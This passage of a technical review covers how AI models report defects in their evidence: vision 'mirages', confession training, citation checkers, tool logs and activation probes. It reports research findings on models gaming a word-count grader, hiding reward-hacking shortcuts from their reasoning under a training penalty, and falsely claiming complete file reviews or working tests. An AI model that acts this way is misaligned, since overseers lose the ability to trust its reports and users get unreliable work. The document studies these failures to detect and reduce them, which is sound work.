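Training on black images eliminated mirages about black images but did not reduce mirages about wrong images. The last row is perhaps the most useful for developers. In that run, the model practised the same refusal sentence on questions that no image could answer, yet it still described black images 91% of the time. Practice at refusing was not enough, so the examples had to show that the right reply depends on the image.

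The choice of wrong images mattered much less, and random ones worked about as well as carefully chosen ones. A single refusal sentence worked as well as two.

The first stage may not be needed. On its own, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45% to 73%. In one comparison, a model trained with only the second stage produced as few mirages as one trained with both (about 6%), declined fewer good images (22% against 29%) and answered more questions correctly. If that holds for other models, developers could get most of the benefit by adding black and mismatched images to their training data.

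### From declining to describing a defect

A model can decline to answer without telling the user what is actually wrong. The model trained with only the second stage declined 22% of correct images when they were sharp, rising to 75% as the researchers blurred them. This is promising because it had never trained on blurred images. But it had learned only two reasons for declining, that an image is blank or that it doesn't show what the question asks about. If it gives the second reason for a blurry photo of a pill bottle, the user will probably check whether they sent the wrong file instead of taking a sharper picture.

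Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-R1*, trained a model to name damage in photos, mainly to get better answers. Their software added random amounts of 16 kinds of damage, such as lens blur, darkness and compression, to 10,000 photos and recorded each kind and its exact strength on a scale from 0 to 1. The model earned 1 point for naming the right kind of damage, minus its error in the strength, and lost 1 point for naming a wrong kind. For a photo with a blur of strength 0.7, the model would earn 0.9 points for answering "blur, 0.6" and lose 1 point for answering "noise".

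As printed, the formula scores correct reports too low when a photo has several defects, because it compares every defect the model names with every real one. If a photo has both blur and noise, a perfect report earns 2 points for the matches but loses 2 because the formula also compares blur with noise and noise with blur. It scores 0, the same as a report that names nothing. With three defects, a perfect report scores −3. The researchers' code may avoid this, but a version adapted for disclosure should count each defect only once.

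A bigger problem for disclosure is that the training rewards confident guesses when a damaged photo can't support an answer. Every training example ends with the correct answer, however badly the damage hid it, and GPT-4o had that answer when it wrote the reasoning. The model therefore learns to name the damage and then work out what the undamaged photo probably showed. This did make it more accurate on damaged photos than the other models that Tang and colleagues tested.

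*CLEAR* (2026) comes closer to disclosure. Its model first assesses whether damage hides critical evidence and, if so, generates a restored picture before answering. Its training examples describe the damage and explain why the evidence is insufficient. But restoration can't recover letters that the damage wiped out completely, so the model fills them in from its prior. A user who gets a drug name read from a restored label needs to know that some of its letters may have been filled in this way.

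*Understanding Degradation with Vision Language Model* (2026) trains a model to describe in words how severe the damage is before giving its type and exact settings, which again guide restoration. Some models can name damage without special training. In *SpaceDG* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the kind of damage from a list and then answered a question about the scene. It recognised most kinds but did much worse on haze and low resolution, and these errors led to wrong answers. Missing low resolution is a serious problem because apps often shrink photos before the model receives them.

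### A proposal for partial defects

None of these methods trains a model to warn users about a partial defect only when it affects the answer. Developers could try to train this behavior by combining TIDE's paired examples with damage of known strength, but this proposal is untested.

A developer starts with a sharp photo of a pill bottle that says "20 mg" and makes several damaged copies. The model then reads each copy many times. The share of correct readings determines which reply the developer trains it to give. The percentages here are invented:

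| Copy of the photo | Correct readings | Reply to train |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 98% | "20 mg." |
| Background blurred | 98% | "20 mg." |
| Label slightly blurred | 97% | "20 mg." |
| First digit smeared | 60% | "The first digit is smeared. It could be 20 or 80 mg, so please check the bottle." |
| Label badly blurred | 12% | "The label is too blurred to read. Please take a sharper photo." |
| Label painted over | 10% | "Something is covering the label. Please take another photo." |

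The second and third rows train the model not to mention harmless blur. The last row shows that the model guesses the strength correctly 10% of the time when the label is hidden, so guessing accounts for almost all of its 12% accuracy on the badly blurred label.

The same approach could work for other evidence. A developer could remove the last 20 pages of a contract or silence five seconds of a recording, and train the model to report what is missing. The developer could also have a program rewrite one article four times, and train the model to report that all five versions come from one source. In each case the developer has a record of the defect and can check the model's report against it.

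Training may change how well the model reads damaged labels, so the developer would have to measure the percentages again and update the replies. Artificial blur also differs from blur caused by a shaky hand, so the final test should use real photos, such as the ones blind people took of household products.

### Confessions

Another approach is to leave the answer unchanged and train the model to write a separate report about it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) calls this report a confession. After the model answers, a system message instructs it to list the instructions it should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and mention any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A second model scores the confession only for honesty. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated loses none of that reward by admitting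 it.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" after the first sentence, which has 11 words, apparently to satisfy a grader that was bad at counting. It wrote in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke the instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases. The share of violations it hid depends on how often it broke the instructions, which this figure doesn't show. The model would have hidden about 1 violation in 18 if it broke them in 80% of cases, but more than 1 in 5 if it broke them in 20%.

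Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why a model might earn more reward by confessing honestly, even when the judge is easy to fool. Suppose a programming task is so hard that honest work passes the tests 10% of the time, while a trick passes 50% of the time. The model gets more reward by cheating. If it then denies cheating in its confession, it might also fool the judge 50% of the time, but an admission that points to the trick is easy to check. As long as the judge accepts that admission more than 50% of the time, the model gets more reward by confessing.

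An OpenAI experiment supports this. It used the same weak judge to train both a model's answers and its confessions on word-counting tasks. The model learned to give answers that exploited the judge's weaknesses, but its confessions became more accurate, until they reported nearly all its failures.

#### What confessions could do for evidence

OpenAI's confessions cover instructions rather than evidence, so the results don't show that a model would report a blurred label or a missing page. But developers could use the same report to ask, for example, which files arrived and which parts the model could not read. A separate report would also help when the answer has to be a bare number, like the field for reporting problems in the earlier invoice example.

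Developers would need to ask the model specific questions about its evidence. Barak and colleagues point out that a model may honestly confess to problems developers ask about but not to those the developers didn't think of. If developers ask only about image quality, the model might never mention that three articles it cited all came from one press release.

A model also can't confess to a weakness it hasn't detected. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from confusion, for example when the model hadn't recognised its own mistake. This is less reassuring for reporting evidence than for reporting cheating, because the model may treat a misread digit exactly like one it read correctly.

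Critics also doubt that honesty will always be the easier choice. An admission of cheating is easy to check, but "I found no problems" can be as hard to check as the answer itself. Suppose a judge notices an unreported defect only 2% of the time and wrongly rejects an accurate report of one 10% of the time, because it can't follow the explanation. Saying nothing then succeeds 98% of the time and reporting the defect 90%, so training would favour silence. Evidence reports are especially vulnerable to this if the judge sees only the text and not the photo. Adding known damage to the training images would help, because the judge could check each report against a record of the damage.

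Reporting what influenced an answer may also be harder for a model than admitting that it broke a rule. Barak and colleagues tested whether a second model could detect the influence of a hint or bias. In many of these tests, the second model did worse with the first model's confession than with its written reasoning. So a model might accurately report that a photo was blurred but be wrong about whether the blur changed its answer.

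Confession training changes the same weights that produce the answers, so it could in theory make the answers worse. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporting in a small add-on that is switched off while the main model writes its answer.

### Penalties that teach silence

Developers sometimes discourage bad behaviour by penalising a model for mentioning it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident. Google meant to penalise the model for shortcuts, such as code that passes the tests without doing the job, but the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

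Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a model that came to discuss its shortcuts less openly but didn't take fewer of them. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less common in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. Over the same period, the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

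If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | about 80 |
| Shortcuts taken silently | 11 | about 46 |
| Total | 100 | about 126 |

Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. The run was small and didn't produce a released model. But mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

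Training could also discourage disclosures about evidence. Users complain about needless caveats, so a developer might give lower scores to answers with caveats. Suppose glare covers the total on an invoice, and the model guesses $480 and adds a warning that the total was hard to read. If the warning lowers its score, the model can raise the score by omitting the warning and still guessing. The user then gets the same unreliable number with no sign that it was hard to read.

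A better reward would penalise the guess whether or not the model admits it. This is possible when the developer added the glare and recorded that it hid the total. The reward should also penalise warnings about defects that aren't there, because otherwise the model could score well by warning about every photo.

The sizes of the two penalties determine how cautious the model becomes. The model loses m points for missing a serious defect and c points for a false warning. If the chance of a serious defect is p, the model loses an average of pm points by staying silent and (1 − p)c points by warning, so it does best to warn whenever p is greater than c/(c + m). For medicine labels, a developer might set m at 9 and c at 1, so that the model warns whenever the chance of a serious defect is above 10%. For film recommendations, equal penalties would raise that threshold to 50%.

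## How can a model's report about its evidence be checked?

Suppose a user photographs an electricity meter and the model replies, "The reading is 48,213. Glare covers the last digit, so I worked it out from your last bill." The reply makes one claim about the photo and another about how the model reached its answer. Anyone with the photo can check the glare. Checking whether the model used the bill is much harder, because it might have guessed the digit and then cited the bill as an explanation. The two claims need different tests because either can be true while the other is false.

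### Planting known defects

A developer can also test a model's claims about its evidence with damaged copies of a photo, like those in the earlier training proposal. The developer could blur one copy of the meter photo, cover the last digit in another, and send a third request with no photo. The model's description of its evidence should differ between requests only where the defects differ. The developer can test claims about provenance the same way, for example by removing an image's signed record.

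*LaunderBench* (2026) applies this idea to search results, where a figure may come from a single anonymous source or from pages that only cite each other. A judge model sorts the answers into four groups: those that present the figure as established, those that call it uncertain, those that point out its weak origin, and those that leave it out. The distinction between the second and third groups is useful because only an answer that points out the weak origin tells the user why the figure is doubtful.

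The results of such tests are easy to misread because, as with warnings about fake images, the share of flags that are right depends on how common defects are. Suppose a test has 1,000 photos, of which 100 are degraded. The model flags 80 of the degraded photos and 90 of the 900 good ones. In real use, perhaps only 2% of photos are degraded. With the same error rates, the results would be:

| | Test: 10% degraded | Real use: 2% degraded |
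|---|---|---|
| Degraded photos flagged | 80 of 100 | 16 of 20 |
| Good photos flagged | 90 of 900 | 98 of 980 |
| Flags that are right | 80 of 170 (47%) | 16 of 114 (14%) |

Test sets usually contain a high proportion of defects, because if only 2% of photos were degraded, a developer would need 5,000 photos to get 100 degraded ones. The share of flags that are correct in such a test is therefore a poor guide to the share in real use. Developers should instead publish both error rates (here 20% of defects missed and 10% of good photos flagged), so that others can calculate the share for their own mix of photos.

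Measuring the false flag rate also requires many good photos. If a model flags none of 100 good photos, its false flag rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. If 2% of photos are degraded and the model catches 80% of those, a 3% false flag rate would mean that only about 35% of its flags are correct.

### Scoring blanket caveats

A model could get a perfect score on a test made up entirely of damaged photos by warning about every photo. Accuracy alone can instead favor a model that warns too little. In the test above, a model that never flagged anything would classify 900 photos correctly, while the model that caught 80 defects classified only 890 correctly.

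Subtracting the share of good inputs flagged from the share of defects flagged solves both problems:

| Behaviour | Defects flagged | Good inputs flagged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Flags nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Flags half at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| The model above | 80% | 10% | 70 |

*GhostCite* (2026) had 13 models judge 100 references, half of them invalid. The most accurate model got 56% right. It caught all 50 invalid references but also rejected 88% of the valid ones, so it would score only 12 here.

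This score weights both kinds of error equally. A developer of an app that reads medicine labels could give missed defects more weight, as in the earlier example of training penalties.

The score should also depend on whether the model names the right defect, as in the earlier test with masked recordings. If the model lists every possible defect, each one that isn't there should count as a false flag.

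### Checking whether a citation supports a claim

A model's citations can be checked against their sources, because the cited page is usually available. Software splits an answer into claims, opens the page cited for each, and uses a second model to check whether the page supports the claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that calls the Taylor series a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook. The cited page is about Taylor series but defines them as infinite sums, so it doesn't support the claim.

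Leung and colleagues put many errors into one long report, then tested eight models as judges on 624 citations from it. The judges caught about 86% of the subtlest false claims and nearly all of the most obvious ones. But they also rejected 18% to 47% of the citations that did support their claims. A developer who used the strictest judge as a reward in training would penalize almost half of the good citations.

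Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, compared five checkers on 208 scientific claims that people had already labelled:

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

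The five checkers assessed the same set of AI-written answers, but the share of citations rated unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18% depending on the checker. A statement such as "5% of our citations are unsupported" therefore means little without the name of the checker.

Error rates also vary with the material. DeBERTa-NLI rejected 75% of the supported claims in the labelled test, but at most about 18% of all citations in the AI-written answers. Goo and colleagues also set a threshold that caught 90% of easy mismatches, in which the cited passage came from the wrong part of a paper. It caught only 37% of harder ones, in which the passage was on the right topic but didn't support the claim.

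Even checking whether a cited work exists is difficult. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that an automatic lookup agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample, partly because the lookup couldn't distinguish invented works from real ones missing from its databases.

A claim can pass a citation check and still be too strong. For example, an answer might cite a real trial in which a drug worked but ignore two others in which it didn't. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) describes a test for this. One AI agent collects support for a claim from all the documents a report cites, while another collects evidence against it. A judge then scores from 1 to 5 how far the claim goes beyond the evidence. At least 22% of the claims from each of seven systems scored 3 or more, and for Gemini Deep Research the share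 was 85% to 93%. A person who scored some of the same claims agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more, so these rates may be too high.

### Comparing the report with the tool log

When a model uses tools, the surrounding software can log every search, page and file. Singha Roy and colleagues used such logs to check whether two models had opened the pages they cited. GPT-5.6 Luna had opened 95 of the 496 pages it cited (19%), and Claude Sonnet 5 had opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). Luna worked mostly from search extracts with a median length of 585 characters, which can easily omit a study's limitations.

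Models seem to represent their evidence more accurately when they read more of it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found unfaithful citations in 6.4% of answers based only on search extracts, compared with 2.3% of answers that cited a page the model had opened. The questions may have differed in other ways, but Singha Roy and colleagues tested the effect directly. When they gave models the full text of the cited documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of claims scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instructions helped much less.

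Logs can also expose false statements about what a model read. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of 100 to 519 files and report what they had covered. A file counted as opened if a tool returned even one line that appeared in no other file. A judge model then compared each report with this record:

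| What happened | Runs (of 1,140) |
|---|---|
| The model opened every file | 366 (32%) |
| It missed files and admitted it | 152 (13%) |
| It missed files and didn't mention it | 213 (19%) |
| It missed files but claimed a complete review | 409 (36%) |

Eighty percent of the incomplete reviews were misleading. The researchers had planted defects in the files, such as a backup job that reported success while failing. Models that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for models that opened every file. The tasks were deliberately demanding, so the rates may be lower in ordinary work.

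A log shows what the model received, but not whether the model used it. In one task, models reviewed mathematical proofs with planted errors. Some restated a faulty step in its correct form and then claimed to have checked the proof line by line. They had apparently substituted a likely version of the text for the actual one, like the models that reported a parrot on the pirate's shoulder.

A log may also confirm an action without confirming the claim based on it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested a plugin with a simulated client. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt. An accurate report would have said that the test was simulated and that nobody had tried the real program yet.

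Some search tools return encrypted results, so an outsider can't tell from the logs how much text the model received. Logs also don't show whether a photo was too blurred to read, because they record only that it arrived.

### Removing or changing a source

A model can answer from memory and then cite a page that happens to agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for Germany's capital and cites a document that says so. The citation is correct, but by the paper's definition it is faithful only if the answer causally depends on the cited document.

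When a model reports that its answer came from a document, one test is to remove the document and ask again. If the model now answers "I don't know", it probably relied on the document. If it gives the same answer, the result is less clear, because the model may have used the document the first time and its memory the second. Changing the document can help. If the document named a fictional country's capital as Torvik, and the model's answer changes to Marn when the document does, the model is using the document.

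Answers can also vary by chance, so the test needs a control. Suppose the answer changes in 30% of cases after the developer removes the source, but also in 25% of cases when the developer asks the same question twice with the source in place. Removing the source then accounts for only about 5 percentage points of the 30%.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested citations by adding words to a source instead of removing them. They asked a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered "Heath Ledger" and cited an article about him. They then copied four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still there.

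Planting four words moved the citation in this way for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The control rate was zero because the model hadn't cited those passages before the change. Three versions of the model trained to search and answer correctly did no better, probably because their training never rewarded accurate citations.

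Khan and Bhuyan point out another interpretation, which is that a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite the cartoon summary once the planted words are in it. They haven't checked by hand how often this explains the result.

### Does the stated reasoning reveal what mattered?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text might show which evidence they used. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question, such as an answer the user seems to favour. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

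*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models on 498 multiple-choice questions with hints. When a hint changed the answer, Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint least often (39.7% of the time) and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often (89.9%). In an earlier study that Young cites, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time.

Users usually rely on the final answer, which mentions the hint much less often than the reasoning does. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55.4% of cases, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning but not in their answer. A developer who checks only the reasoning would therefore count many disclosures that users never received.

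The exact rates depend on how researchers identify an acknowledgement. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Hints also differ from defects in evidence, so researchers could test disclosure better by planting an unreliable document, confirming that it changed the answer, and then checking the answer for a warning.

### Reading the model's activations

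A probe could in principle detect whether a model used an image even when neither its answer nor its reasoning reveals this. *Mirage Probes* tested the idea on two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

The researchers labelled answers by comparing the model's replies with and without the image. They labelled a reply given with the image mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in very similar words without it. They labelled the reply non-mirage-like if the model expressed uncertainty or said it couldn't answer without the image. They left out unclear cases.

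A probe could learn to recognise the topic of a question instead of the mirage. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times. Some questions produced a mirage-like reply with one wording and a non-mirage-like reply with another, and these became matched pairs with the same image and nearly the same question. The researchers also trained a classifier that used only the words in the replies. These are the results for radiology questions, where guessing would get 50%:

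| Method | Ovis2.5-2B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the reply | 62% | 59% |
| Probe on activations with the image | 75% | 72% |
| Probe on the difference between activations with and without the image | 97% | 96% |

The ordinary probe beat the word classifier, so unlike the probe for clinical evidence grades, it probably detected more than wording. But this advantage depended on the matched pairs. When the researchers used all their labelled radiology questions, the word classifier scored 75% against the probe's 68% for Ovis, and 77% against 61% for Qwen.

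The 97% score is less impressive than it looks because the researchers defined the labels by comparing runs with and without the image. This probe compares the same runs, so it may be recovering much of what determined the label. The probe also has little practical use, because a developer who has already run the model both ways can compare the two replies directly. The ordinary probe needs only one run, but it is wrong about a quarter of the time.

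*Mirage Probes* also suggests that mirages have two causes. In some, the model may get the answer from clues in the question. In others, it may form something like a false image internally. To measure the clues, the researchers compared the probability of the correct answer a* given the question Q with its probability given only "What is the answer?":

PHI = log p(a* | Q) − log p(a* | "What is the answer?")

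If the question raises the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 30%, the index is ln 3, or about 1.1. For Ovis, the index averaged 1.20 on questions from many academic subjects, so the text of those questions made the correct answer much more likely. The average was −0.41 on the radiology questions, so clues in the text don't easily explain those mirages. If clues aren't the cause there, rewriting test questions to remove them would prevent only some mirages. The researchers call their two-cause explanation a hypothesis and haven't tested it by changing the activations.

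Activations also don't always add useful information. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal workings, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting the results of experiments that changed the model's input. Outsiders usually can't run probes on commercial models because they have no access to the activations.

### Shared blind spots

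Many of these checks use a second model as a judge. If both models receive the same shrunken photo, in which a 3 looks like an 8, the judge may confirm the wrong reading. Suppose the tested model and the judge each miss 20% of defects. Both will miss 4% of defects if their errors are independent, but 20% if they miss the same ones.

As in training, it is better to give the judge information that the tested model lacks, such as the original photo, the record of the planted defect, or a caption of the image, as in the tests of TIDE. Adding more judges with the same weaknesses would not help much.

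### Behaviour outside tests

A model may also behave differently when a request looks like a test. Smyth and colleagues used ordinary tasks and neutral wording to reduce this risk. They note that if models overclaim more when nothing suggests that anyone is checking, the true rates of overclaiming are higher than the measured ones.

Developers can keep checking a model's reports after its release. Software can compare a claim such as "I read all 60 pages" with the tool log in every conversation. With users' permission, a developer could also damage copies of their photos and run them through the model in the background with the users' original questions. These requests would look like ordinary use but contain known defects.

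Finding defects that the model missed in real photos takes more work, because people have to examine unflagged photos. In the earlier example with 2% of photos degraded, the model misses only 4 defects among 886 unflagged photos, so reviewers would have to look at about 220 photos to find each one.
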